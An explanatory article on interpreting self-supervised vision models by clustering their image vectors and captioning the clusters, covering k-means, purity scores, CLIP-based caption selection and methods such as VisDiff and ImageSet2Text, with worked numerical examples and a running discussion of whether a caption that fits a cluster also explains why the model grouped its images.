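# Interpreting learned visual representations by captioning clusters of images

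## Image clusters, captions and the question of what groups the images

Cluster captioning is a way to find out what a computer vision model has learned. The model turns each image into a list of numbers. Researchers sort the images into groups with similar numbers, then write or generate a short caption describing what the images in each group have in common. Captions are most useful for models that learned from images alone, because those models have no list of categories that could name the groups. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) gave the problem its present form in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, where they tested whether people can recognise such groups and built a system that captions them automatically. However, a caption can fit most images in a group without describing the property that caused them to be grouped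 together.

### From an image to a vector

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. From these, a vision model computes a much shorter list, called the image's representation. The model is a function f that maps an image x to a vector f(x) of D numbers, which is a point in D-dimensional space. The individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves; the information is in the distances between points. For example, two photographs of the same street usually lie closer together than a photograph of a street and one of a bowl of soup.

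Training shapes these distances. In supervised training, people label the images and the network learns to predict the labels. Self-supervised training replaces these labels with a task whose answers come from the images themselves, such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order or restoring the colours of a grey one. Researchers call this a pretext task because they want the useful representations the network has to form to solve it, not the solution itself.

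One of the two models in the founding study is MoCo, which He, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. Its exercise is to recognise two altered views of the same image. The training program cuts two random crops from a photograph, shifts their colours at random, and sometimes mirrors a crop or turns it grey. The network converts each view into a vector of 128 numbers. Training then pulls the two vectors together and pushes them away from the vectors of other images. For a view q with its partner k₊, the quantity that training makes small is

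−log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

The dot product q·k measures how similar two vectors are, and the sum runs over the partner and a large set of other images. The constant τ (0.07 in MoCo) controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when the partner is far more similar to q than any of the other images are.

A network trained this way can still group images by colour, even though it must match views whose colours differ. The colour shifts are limited, and colour can still help to tell one image from a thousand others. Laina and colleagues did find MoCo clusters of dogs with similar fur colour. We can get some idea of what the vectors contain from the training method, but we still have to check by looking at the clusters.

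### From vectors to clusters

The most common algorithm for grouping vectors is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and places k starting centres among the vectors. The algorithm assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until no vector changes cluster. Each step either lowers the average squared distance between the vectors and their centres or leaves it unchanged.

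In a small example, five images have vectors of only two numbers each: A (1, 1), B (1, 3), C (4, 2), D (9, 1) and E (9, 3). The user wants two clusters and starts with centres on A and C. B is nearer to A, at a squared distance of 4 against 10, while D and E are nearer to C. The centres move to the averages of {A, B} and {C, D, E}, which are (1, 2) and (7.33, 2). C is then nearer to the first centre (9 against 11.1), so it joins A and B. The new averages are (2, 2) and (9, 2), no image changes cluster, and the algorithm stops. The average squared distance from an image to its cluster's centre has fallen to 2, from 4.13 after the centres first moved.

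Nothing in this arithmetic refers to what the images show. A, B and C might all be dogs, or all be out of focus.

MoCo produces vectors but doesn't group them, so Laina and colleagues ran k-means on its vectors afterwards, with k set to 3,000. SeLa, the other model in their study, finds its clusters during training. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) describes the method, which alternates between training the network as an ordinary classifier on fixed cluster labels and reassigning the labels to suit the fixed network's predictions. This procedure alone could reach a worthless solution in which every image has the same label and the network predicts it perfectly. Asano and colleagues prevent this by requiring clusters of equal size, which means roughly 430 images per cluster when the 1.28 million training photographs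 are divided into 3,000 clusters.

A more recent self-supervised model is Meta's DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) used k-means on an even larger scale to help choose the model's training images. They grouped about 17 billion Instagram images into unnamed clusters on five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, and drew a balanced sample of 1.7 billion images from them.

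### What existing labels can tell about a cluster

A clustering algorithm outputs numbered groups of images, and these groups need not match familiar categories. Asano and colleagues point out that one can cluster the same images equally well by colour, size, type of object or viewpoint. SeLa can therefore learn several clusterings at once, and Laina and colleagues used the first of ten.

The cheapest way to interpret a cluster is to compare it with labels that people have already made. The usual choice is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which each image carries one of 1,000 category names. Laina and colleagues summarise the comparison in a score called purity:

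purity = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, which measures how mixed they are. It equals the sum of p log p over all labels, with the sign reversed, where p is each label's share of the cluster. K is the number of available labels, here 1,000, not the number of clusters. Purity is 1 when all images share a label, because H is then zero, and 0 when all 1,000 labels are equally common.

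If a cluster holds eight photographs, four labelled "bassinet", two "crib", one "diaper" and one "bib", then H, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75. The logarithm of 1,000 is 9.97, so purity is 1 − 1.75/9.97, or about 0.82. This score is high even though only half the images share a label, so purity is not a percentage of agreement. A purity of 0.5 corresponds to an even mixture of about 32 labels, and a purity of 0.3, roughly the lowest in the study, to an even mixture of about 126.

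A low score can mean that the images have nothing in common, or that they share something for which ImageNet has no label. Laina and colleagues found a SeLa cluster of images of babies. ImageNet has no category for babies, and the most common label in the cluster is "bassinet", the basket that many of them lie in. The cluster has mediocre purity, though it is easy to see what the images share.

Allowing only one label per image causes a related problem. A later paper by Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022), describes two clusters that both fit the ImageNet label "French horn". Knowing whether a person appears in the picture helps to tell them apart, but the label doesn't include that information.

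These are single cases, but the 2020 study also compares groupings across the whole collection. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means identical groupings, SeLa's clusters scored 40.7 against the ImageNet labels and MoCo's scored 37.3. The two sets of clusters scored 44.0 against each other. SeLa and MoCo are trained quite differently, yet their clusters match each other somewhat more closely than either set matches the human categories, which suggests that both models learned some of the same unlabelled regularities. A caption can describe such a regularity because, unlike a label, it does not have to come from a fixed list.

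### Captions that fit and captions that explain

The images in a cluster may share semantic content or low-level visual features. Semantic content is what an image shows, meaning its objects, scenes and actions. Low-level visual features describe how the image looks regardless of its content, and include colour, texture, simple shape, blur and layout. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi sort properties on a range from "dog" and "avocado" at one end to "striped" and "red" at the other. They count materials such as wood and brick among the lower-level properties, although a brick wall is also an object.

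A hypothetical cluster contains 100 photographs in which bold black and white stripes fill the frame. Eighty-five show zebras at close range, and the rest show a pedestrian crossing, piano keys, a barcode and a few striped shirts. Photographs of distant zebras, whose stripes blur into grey, are in other clusters. The caption "bold black and white stripes" explains why the piano keys are in the cluster and the distant zebras are not. The caption "zebras" explains neither, so it is wrong about the grouping, even though it is true of 85 of the images and most readers who looked through them would accept it.

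Even the wrong caption would help people identify images from the cluster. Someone could be given the caption "zebras" and two images, one from the cluster and one picked at random from the rest, and asked which belongs to the cluster. The zebra pictures would lead to the right answer 85 times in 100, and guessing on the remaining 15 would add seven or eight more. A caption can therefore name the wrong property and still lead to the right answer more than nine times out of ten.

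In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation of a language-processing system plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to models that handle images and text together. A faithful caption for a cluster names the property by which the model groups the images. In k-means, this property moves an image's vector towards the centre of the cluster. Removing it from a picture should move the vector away from the centre, while changing only the rest of the picture should leave the vector where it is.

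Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. On their view, human judgement measures only plausibility. This clearly applies to a person who reads a caption and rates it. It is less clear whether it applies to the tests in the founding study, where people use the caption to sort images and the model's own grouping decides whether they are right. Laina and colleagues regard such a test as a measure of faithfulness. The zebra example gives some reason to doubt this, since the score depends heavily on which images the testers choose as wrong answers.

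*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a similar worry about language models. It discusses a method in which one network describes a model's internal state in English and a second network rebuilds the state from the description. A successful reconstruction proves that the text contains enough information to identify the state. The text may not explain what the state does, because a description of something that merely accompanies the state could identify it just as well. Similarly, the caption "zebras" can identify the striped cluster among 3,000 others without explaining what groups its images.

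The grouping property is harder to identify if all 100 photographs show close-up zebras and every close-up zebra in the collection is among them. "Zebras" and "stripes" then fit the cluster equally well, and deciding between them would require a new picture, of a zebra without stripes. The property may also have no short name, or several properties may act together. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist and recommend degrees of faithfulness, which suits captions well. If stripes group the images, "striped animals" is a more faithful caption than "zebras", though still not fully faithful.

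### One space for images and texts

Many captioning methods need to measure how well a text fits an image. The standard tool is CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns images into vectors, and the other turns texts into vectors of the same length. The researchers trained the two networks together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text.

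Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion false pairs. After training, images and texts with related meanings lie near one another in a shared space. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the example of the phrase "a photo of a cat", whose vector is very similar to that of a cat picture.

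A program can use CLIP to score thousands of candidate captions against every image in a cluster within minutes. The scores reflect how people on the internet write about pictures, and they are computed in CLIP's space, not the space of the model under study. In the invented cluster, "a photo of a zebra" would score very well on 85 of the images. Such scores can help establish that a caption is true of the images, but they don't show why a model such as MoCo grouped them together.

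### Images that activate a single feature

Image groups can come from clusters or from a single internal feature of a model, such as a neural network filter that responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. Laina and colleagues define a group broadly enough to cover both cases. Any rule that either includes or excludes each image defines a group, whether the rule is "nearest to this centre" or "this filter responds above a threshold".

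In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure for captioning a feature. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few of 8,192 directions, and treat each direction as a feature. For each image in a large set, they average the feature's strength over all positions in the image. They then give the five images with the highest averages, called the feature's top-activating images, to a vision-language model, which looks for a common pattern and describes it.

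Captioning a feature then resembles captioning a cluster and has similar difficulties, because the caption again depends on what the selected images happen to share. However, an image can activate many features at once, while it belongs to exactly one k-means cluster. A feature also has a strength at each position in the image, so researchers can cover the areas where it is inactive before they ask for a caption. They can't do this with a cluster of whole-image vectors, which has no such map. Finally, a SeLa cluster has hundreds of members, while a feature caption is usually based on the five images that activate the feature most strongly. Five images can easily share something by coincidence. If each of them shows a bird on a branch, the vision-language model will probably write about birds, even if the feature responds to the branches. Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias.

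## Captions made by summarising descriptions of single images

When Laina and colleagues set out to caption image clusters automatically, there were no examples of well-captioned clusters to train a network on. Programs could already caption single photographs, so the researchers borrowed an idea from automatic text summarisation. Their system captions every image in a cluster separately, then selects the caption that best represents them all. Many later systems also turn each image into words but condense the words in other ways.

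### Selecting one caption from hundreds

The captioning network was trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of images and the short descriptions attached to them on web pages. A second network, Sentence-BERT, converts each caption into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so that captions with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The distance d between two captions is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

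Let S be the captions from one cluster and R the captions of all images outside it. The system chooses

D = arg min over s in S of [ (1/|S|) Σ d(s, s⁺) − (1/|R|) Σ d(s, s⁻) ]

Here s⁺ runs over the other captions in S, s⁻ runs over the captions in R, and "arg min" means the caption s with the lowest value in brackets. This value is low for a caption that is close to the other captions in its cluster and far from captions elsewhere. Without the subtracted part, very general captions would have an advantage. Laina and colleagues give the example of "organism", which may be true of a whole cluster but also fits many others.

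Suppose the invented striped cluster had only four images, three of zebras and one of a pedestrian crossing. The captioning network generates captions A to D, and the made-up distances between them are as follows.

| Caption | to A | to B | to C | to D | Average in cluster | Average outside | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a zebra standing in the grass | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.85 | −0.50 |
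| B: two zebras drinking water | 0.30 | – | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.45 |
| C: an animal standing outdoors | 0.30 | 0.40 | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| D: a person crossing the road | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | – | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

The distances from A to the other three captions add up to 1.40. Dividing by four, the number of captions in the cluster, gives 0.35, and subtracting 0.85 gives −0.50. This is the lowest value, so the cluster's caption is "a zebra standing in the grass". Without the subtracted term, the caption would be C, which is closest to the rest of the cluster because it is vague.

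With cosine distances, the choice depends on only two averages. Let m and r be the average vectors of the captions in S and R, with every caption vector scaled to length 1. For a caption with vector v, the value in brackets equals v·(r − m), so the system selects the caption whose vector has the largest dot product with m − r. This calculation takes little compute, even for more than a million captions. A word that appears in only a few captions has little influence on the result, because it barely changes the average.

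Laina and colleagues tested the parts of the formula with an image search engine. They searched for each SeLa cluster's caption, retrieved ten pictures and counted how often SeLa put a picture in the cluster that the caption came from. With the full formula, 7.9% of the pictures went to the right cluster. Removing the subtracted part, which contrasts a cluster with the others, lowered this only slightly, to 7.6%. Measuring distance by shared words instead of sentence vectors lowered it to 6.1%. All three rates are far above chance, which is one in 3,000.

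### What a selected caption leaves out

In tests with people, the selected captions were almost as useful as hand-written ones. But each one is a sentence that the network wrote for a single image, which limits what it can contain. None of the four captions in the example mentions stripes, so no choice of distances could produce a caption about stripes. A person who sees pictures of a zebra and a pedestrian crossing side by side may notice the stripes, but the captioning network never receives two images together. Laina and colleagues also point out that the training data for captioning networks contains few descriptions of textures and patterns, and some of their real clusters got captions about an object for this reason.

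A caption for one image can also include details that don't apply to the others. The winning caption in the example mentions grass, though one image shows zebras at the water and another shows a road.

The 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions, and the 3,000 MoCo clusters only 2,070. "Biological species perched on a branch" is the caption of 27 SeLa clusters and 36 MoCo clusters, and 18 SeLa clusters have the garbled caption "a dog in a dog". The subtracted part of the formula does little to prevent such repetition because it averages over all captions outside the cluster, and 26 other clusters of birds make up less than 1% of those.

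Two clusters with the same caption may be fragments of one group that the algorithm split arbitrarily. If there is a real difference between them, their shared caption does not describe it. Laina and colleagues looked through the dog clusters and found that both models tended to group the images by fur, colour, surroundings, activity and even pose, rather than by breed. Captions such as "dogs in the grass" describe the surroundings and perhaps the activity, but not the fur or the viewpoint.

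The method does better when captions often mention the difference between clusters. ImageNet has a single label for volleyball, but SeLa separated indoor games from beach games, and the selected captions reflect this difference.

### Voting for a text with CLIP

CLIP can score ready-made texts against images directly, which makes it possible to skip the captioning step. Chu, Tong and colleagues (2023) used these scores to caption clusters in *Image Clustering via the Principle of Rate Reduction*. They formed the clusters from CLIP's image vectors, which they refined with a few extra network layers so that vectors from different clusters were nearly perpendicular. To caption a cluster, they computed the cosine similarity between each image and every text on a list of candidates, and kept only each image's five highest scores. They then added up each text's scores across the cluster and chose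 the text with the highest total.

In the invented cluster of 100 striped photographs, "zebra" might score 0.30 on each of the 85 zebra pictures and miss the top five on the other 15, for a total of 25.5. If "black and white stripes" scores 0.24 on all 100 images and always reaches the top five, its total is 24, slightly lower than that of "zebra" even though it fits more images. If five words about animals and savannas ranked above it on every zebra picture, only the other 15 images would count, and its total would drop to 3.6.

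A text can be chosen only if it is on the candidate list. Chu and colleagues used just over 3,000 candidates, consisting of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and words they asked GPT-4 to generate. In the prompts they quote, they asked for 2,000 names of objects and creatures, 100 art styles and 100 words for the content of paintings, but not for colours, textures or kinds of blur.

The art words made a difference on WikiArt, a collection of paintings that the system divided into 20 clusters. One caption was "analytical cubism", which describes how a picture looks more than what it shows. Voting can therefore name a visual style if the list includes the right words. Chu and colleagues present their captions only as examples and don't score them, so it is unknown how often voting finds the best available text.

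Voting also produces a winner when none of the candidates fits. *Viral Images* (2026), a study of photographs reprinted in historical American newspapers, avoids this with an extra category. It averages the CLIP vectors of all images in a cluster and compares the average with a short list of labels such as "portrait" and "group of people". If the best match scores below 0.24, the cluster goes into "other". A statistical procedure had suggested a threshold of 0.2485, but this left many clusters of advertisements without a clear label, so the researchers lowered it slightly. They had written the list after looking through the clusters, so people had to notice a common property before the program could assign it.

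Chu and colleagues use CLIP both to compute the vectors they cluster and to score the captions. If another model forms the clusters, it may group images by features that CLIP is less sensitive to. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP with DINO, a self-supervised predecessor of DINOv3, on pairs of images that one model places close together (similarity above 0.8) and the other doesn't (below 0.5). CLIP's similarities mostly depended on the objects and written text in the images, while DINO was more sensitive to colour schemes. CLIP could therefore choose a caption about an object for images that DINO grouped by colour.

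### Counting keywords

Another way to condense many descriptions is to count words. Stephan, Miklautz and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Guided Image Clustering*, asked the vision-language model BLIP-2 "Which keywords describe the image?" and collected six answers for each image. They then ranked each cluster's keywords by frequency and kept the top two. If a keyword appeared in the descriptions of more than one cluster, they replaced it with the next most frequent one.

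For a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, this produced descriptions such as "bridge, river", "classroom, teacher" and "kitchen, wood". Unlike the method of Laina and colleagues, counting can combine words from different images. It can also pick out a property that appears only in passing in BLIP-2's image descriptions, such as the material "wood" here, if it recurs often enough, but it can't find a property that those descriptions leave out. The rule against shared keywords can remove a correct answer. If one cluster held striped animals and another striped clothes, "striped" would disappear from both descriptions, even if it was the main property in each.

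Stephan and colleagues scored the descriptions by their similarity to the datasets' category names. All ten descriptions of scenes matched, although the clustering had put only 68 to 75% of the images in the right group. For a dataset of facial expressions, only a quarter of the descriptions matched, which Stephan and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the generated text. The score can also be too strict. For example, "ping pong, table tennis" did not count as a match for the category "TableTennis". Like purity, the score depends on human categories, so it is of little use for clusters that a model formed by some other property.

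### Summaries written by a language model

Language models can turn keywords or captions into a readable sentence. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) combines this with counting. A vision-language model first answers questions about each image, producing tags for people, appearance, objects, setting and actions. The language model Qwen2.5-72B then receives the most common tags in a cluster with their counts, and an instruction to give more weight to the frequent ones. It writes a concrete label of up to 15 words and a more general label for the type of situation. These labels can use words that appear in none of the tags, but the initial questions still determine which kinds of property the tags describe.

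The most detailed comparison of such summaries comes from the consulting firm Ankura, which works with large image collections that lawyers search for evidence. In *Leveraging Machine Learning and Large Language Models for Automated Image Clustering*, Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) used VGG16, an older image-recognition network, to compute vectors for 16,240 photographs from a construction project. They then used k-means to divide the photographs into 20 clusters averaging 812 images each. A vision-language model captioned every image, and GPT-4o-mini summarised the captions. The paper identifies the captioning model inconsistently, as a Microsoft product in the description of the method and as OpenAI's vision model in the description of the experiments.

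Mao and colleagues first varied which captions the language model received. They compared all captions in the cluster with five ways of choosing 20 images:

- at random
- nearest to the cluster's centre
- spread evenly over different distances from the centre
- 60% from near the centre, 20% from the edge and 20% at random from in between
- at random, but with a preference for distances at which many images lie

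Each summary was scored by comparing it with the captions of all images in the cluster. Mean similarity is the average cosine similarity between the summary's vector and the captions' vectors. Coverage is the share of images whose captions have a similarity of at least 0.50 to the summary.

The choice of images made little difference. Four of the five samples matched or slightly beat the full set of captions in mean similarity, and the evenly spread sample was slightly worse. All five samples had coverage about 2 to 5 percentage points higher than the full set, perhaps because a long list contains more noise and repetition. Captions from about 2.5% of the images in an average cluster were therefore enough.

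The instructions mattered more. The standard prompt is a direct request for a short description of the common theme and visual patterns. A chain-of-thought prompt instead takes the model through five steps, from listing common keywords to writing the description. Mao and colleagues also tested a method without a language model. It ranks words by TF-IDF, a weighting that favours words frequent in one cluster and rare in the others, then keeps only the nouns among the top seven and inserts them into a fixed sentence.

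| Method (20 random images per cluster) | Mean similarity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, standard prompt | 0.51 | 58.1% |
| Language model, chain-of-thought prompt | 0.46 | 41.6% |
| Frequent nouns in a fixed sentence | 0.46 | 36% |

The standard prompt beat the chain-of-thought prompt in mean similarity in all 20 clusters. It also beat the noun method in all but one, a cluster of close-up pictures of documents. In one cluster, coverage was 76.2% with the standard prompt and 5.0% with chain of thought. Such large gaps are partly a result of the threshold, because the average similarities lie close to 0.50 and a small shift can move many images across the threshold.

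These scores measure agreement with the captions and are calculated without the photographs or the VGG16 vectors. If VGG16 had grouped some photographs because they were dark and blurred, but the captions mentioned only scaffolding and concrete, the summary "scaffolding and concrete" would score well and "dark, blurred photographs" would score badly. This may also be why images near the centre were no better than random ones. The central images should show the grouping property most clearly, but their captions may leave it out.

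Some of the prompt's instructions are also hard to follow. One is to name features that set the cluster apart from others, but the language model receives captions from only one cluster. Another is to name consistent visual patterns, which the model can find only if the captions describe them. The noun method is more limited because it discards every adjective, so it could never output "red" or "blurred". Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one collection and that a summary can be no better than the clusters and captions it is based on.

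A vision-language model could avoid the loss of detail by looking at the images directly. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a system that finds recurring errors in machine-written captions. One step groups images whose captions contain the same error and names something the images share. For example, one model often mentioned handbags that weren't there when the photograph showed a bus. In tests on everyday photographs, the system named the right object among its first five answers 69.7% of the time when a language model read one caption per image, and 62.5% when a vision-language model saw the images. With a different method of scoring the image groups, the results were 62.8% and 63.9%.

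Giving the model captions therefore worked about as well as giving it the images, at least for this task. But every correct answer was one of 80 common object categories, which captions usually mention. The result may not hold for clusters united by colour, texture or blur. On chest X-rays, where ordinary captions probably miss more of the important details, the four best configurations all included the images in the model's input.

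### One label for two thousand images

Pinterest, a platform for collecting and searching images, uses cluster labels in a commercial product. *Scaling Taxonomy-Free Image Labeling with Generative AI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that attaches phrases such as "earth tones" or "linen pants" to a picture, so that users can search for more images like it. Running a vision-language model on billions of images would be too expensive, so the company uses k-means to split the collection into large partitions and then into clusters of about 2,000 images. A vision-language model labels the images nearest to each cluster's centre, and the rest of the cluster gets the same labels. For a new image, the system finds the nearest centre and looks up the stored phrases. This reduces the cost of labelling to 0.05% of the cost of labelling every image individually.

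A label taken from the images at a cluster's centre is correct for the whole cluster only if the other members share the property it names. For example, "earth tones" may accurately describe the central images but be wrong for most of the others if colour played no part in the grouping. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues report that vectors designed to encode colour can give better colour labels.

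Raters gave the descriptive phrases an average of 2.51 out of 3 for relevance and found 4% irrelevant. In an experiment with users in the United States and Canada, engagement with the images that followed was 79% higher with the phrases than without them. The system also suggests changes to a picture, such as a different colour or length for a dress. These suggestions scored 3.5 out of 4, and users clicked on them 69.5% more often than on suggestions that a GPT model wrote from a text summary of the image.

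The ratings are good evidence that the phrases are true of the images and useful to people. But as with "zebras" and "stripes", "linen pants" and "earth tones" could both describe a cluster whose images were grouped by only one of those properties.

### When the text comes before the clusters

In some methods, the descriptions determine the clusters as well as their names. *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces IC|TC, which lets the user state in words how to sort the images, for example by action, location or mood. A vision-language model describes each image in terms of this criterion, and a language model gives each description a label. The language model then merges the labels into the desired number of cluster names and assigns each description to one of them.

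Kwon and colleagues sorted the same 9,532 photographs of people in three ways. Their groups matched human labels for 77% of the images when sorted by action, 82% by location and 79% by mood. They also sorted 700 pictures of people with musical instruments. When they asked for seven groups, the pictures were divided by individual instrument, and when they asked for two, the pictures were divided into brass and strings.

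The names fit these clusters by construction, because each name existed before its cluster and was used to choose the images in it. A poor description can still put an image in the wrong group, but there is no hidden grouping property to discover. The names also do not explain the representation of a model such as MoCo, because the procedure does not use MoCo's vectors. Replacing MoCo with a different model would leave every name and cluster unchanged.

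*Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) doesn't need the user to supply a criterion. It has a language model read the captions of a collection and propose ten ways to sort the images. The proposals can reveal what the captions have in common, but again no vision model has grouped the images.

The clusters of Stephan and colleagues belong here too, because they ran k-means on vectors of the generated text rather than the images. Their results depended on the question they asked BLIP-2. When they asked which room a picture showed, kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms formed clear clusters, but bridges and towers did not. Their keyword counting, however, works for any set of clusters. Applied to clusters of MoCo vectors, it would describe groups that MoCo formed, though the descriptions would be limited by the words BLIP-2 generates.

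## Captions proposed by a model and checked against other images

Most methods that summarise descriptions of single images never test the finished caption. Propose-and-check methods add this step. A language model examines a small sample of the images and proposes many captions. A second model, such as CLIP, then measures how well each caption fits the whole set and, in some methods, how poorly it fits other images. This saves computation because the language model needs only a few dozen images, while CLIP can score its proposals against thousands. These methods can still miss a good caption, because the first model may not propose it or the second may reject it.

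### Ranking the differences between two sets

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VisDiff, a system that describes how a set of images A differs from a set B. A caption counts as correct if it is true of A more often than of B. To caption a cluster, one would use it as A and other images as B.

VisDiff draws 20 random images from each of two sets, A and B, and captions them with BLIP-2. GPT-4 reads the 40 captions and lists ten concepts that fit A better than B. VisDiff does this three times with fresh samples, which produces about 30 candidates. CLIP then computes the similarity between each candidate and every image in both sets.

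A candidate caption's score is the probability that a random image from A is more similar to it than a random image from B. This score, known as the AUROC, is 1 if the caption separates the sets perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Suppose three images from A have similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to a caption, and three from B have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18. The image from A has the higher similarity in eight of the nine pairs, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. VisDiff also discards any candidate whose similarities don't differ significantly between the sets.

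In one example, set A shows horse races and set B shows other kinds of riding. "Horses racing on track" scored 0.91, "horse racing events" 0.87 and "multiple jockeys" 0.70. The caption "horses" would probably score close to 0.5, because horses appear throughout both sets.

To test the system, Dunlap and colleagues built a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. GPT-4 wrote 150 pairs of short descriptions at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers collected the first 100 image search results for each description. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with different kinds of images from the same categories, such as sketches, embroidery, scenes at dusk or pictures with a lot of red.

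| Pairs | Example | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
| Medium (50) | SUVs or sedans on a road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard (50) | sushi with salmon or with tuna | 61% | 80% |
| Altered ImageNet (37) | pencil sketches or photographs | 78% | 96% |

Top-1 is the highest-ranked caption and top-5 is the best of the first five. GPT-4 graded each caption, giving one point for a full match with the known difference and half a point for a partial match. The percentages are therefore average grades, not shares of correct answers. The grades correlated at 0.80 with the average judgement of four people.

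The task is not trivial for people either. When annotators described the differences between the image sets, they included the benchmark's answer 76% of the time. The system tolerated some mixing of the sets. Its top-1 score fell from 63% to 49% when Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two hard sets.

These scores reflect the abilities of 2023 models, but the comparisons between versions of the system are of more lasting interest because they separate the contribution of the proposals from that of the check. On the hard pairs, GPT-4's own order of proposals scored 54% (top-1) and 68% (top-5), compared with 61% and 80% when CLIP ranked them. The choice of checker made a larger difference. The top-1 score was only 38% when the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 answered yes or no to whether each image contained the proposed concept, and 31% when a language model answered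 the same question from the image's caption. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its graded scores, which can reflect small differences in how well images fit a caption.

They also tried giving GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, 40 pictures arranged in one grid. Its proposals did slightly worse than the caption-based ones on the hard pairs (57% top-1), perhaps because the grid shrinks each picture. Its proposals did better on the altered ImageNet pairs (86% against 78%), many of which differ in style or colour. This fits the suspicion that captions of single images leave out how the images look, although the caption-based version had a slightly higher top-5 score (96% against 92%).

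An appendix to *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* lists all the pairs. Quite a few concern low-level visual features: green versus red apples, round versus square plates, butterflies with spotted versus striped wings, and abstract paintings in warm versus cool colours. These pairs are spread across the difficulty levels and not scored separately, so the benchmark does not measure whether VisDiff names appearance as reliably as objects. No pair covers differences in position, size or image quality, such as blur.

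### Describing one set by repeated questions

Unlike VisDiff, which needs two sets of images, *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) describes a single set in a paragraph. It keeps its findings in a graph that starts with only the word "image" and three open branches for content, background and style. The style branch makes the system look for appearance even when the objects are more conspicuous.

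In each round, the system picks an open branch and ten random images. GPT-4o-mini writes a question about that branch, for example about the colours in a desert landscape, and answers it for each image. It then condenses the ten answers into one hypothesis, such as "the desert is golden yellow", and suggests further branches, such as shade and brightness.

Ten images may be unrepresentative, so the system also prepares more general versions of the hypothesis, such as "warm colour" for "golden yellow". It takes these from WordNet, a database that links English words to broader and narrower terms. CLIP then tests the versions on the whole set, starting with the most general. For each image, the program checks whether the closest text is the hypothesis (or a narrower term for it) or an alternative under the same broader term. A hypothesis passes if at least 80% of the images are closest to it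 or to one of its narrower terms. The system adds the most specific hypothesis that passes to the graph.

Suppose the set contains 200 desert photographs. If 180 of them (90%) are closer to "warm colour" than to its alternatives, "warm colour" passes. If only 140 (70%) are closer to "golden yellow" than to other colours, "golden yellow" fails, and the description will mention warm colours instead. The process ends when no branches remain or when five rounds in a row add nothing. GPT-4o-mini then turns the graph into text.

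For a set of portraits, the resulting description includes 17th-century clothing and ruffled collars, but also dark, earthy tones and an indistinct background. For a set of decorative dolphin patterns, it includes a cartoon-like, abstract style.

Riccio and colleagues shortened each description to a caption and tested the captions on two new datasets. The first contains 116 sets of web images, and the images in each set originally had the same caption. The second contains 105 sets of paintings from WikiArt, and the paintings in each set share a style, a genre and sometimes an artist. A typical reference caption is "Landscapes in Romanticism Style". The table gives the average score from a language model that compared the generated captions with the references.

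| Method | Sets with the same web caption | Sets with the same artistic style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, one random image | 0.302 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4V, nine images in a grid | 0.284 | 0.208 |
| Summary of GPT-4V's captions of all images | 0.129 | 0.075 |
| ImageSet2Text | 0.345 | 0.248 |

A single image was almost enough for the first dataset but of little use for the second, which consists of paintings. A painting has a subject, a palette, a period and a technique, and only comparing it with the others in its set can show which of these they share. Summarising captions of individual paintings hardly helped, but looking at nine paintings together did. This is some of the clearest evidence that the single-image captions in older methods miss shared properties of style.

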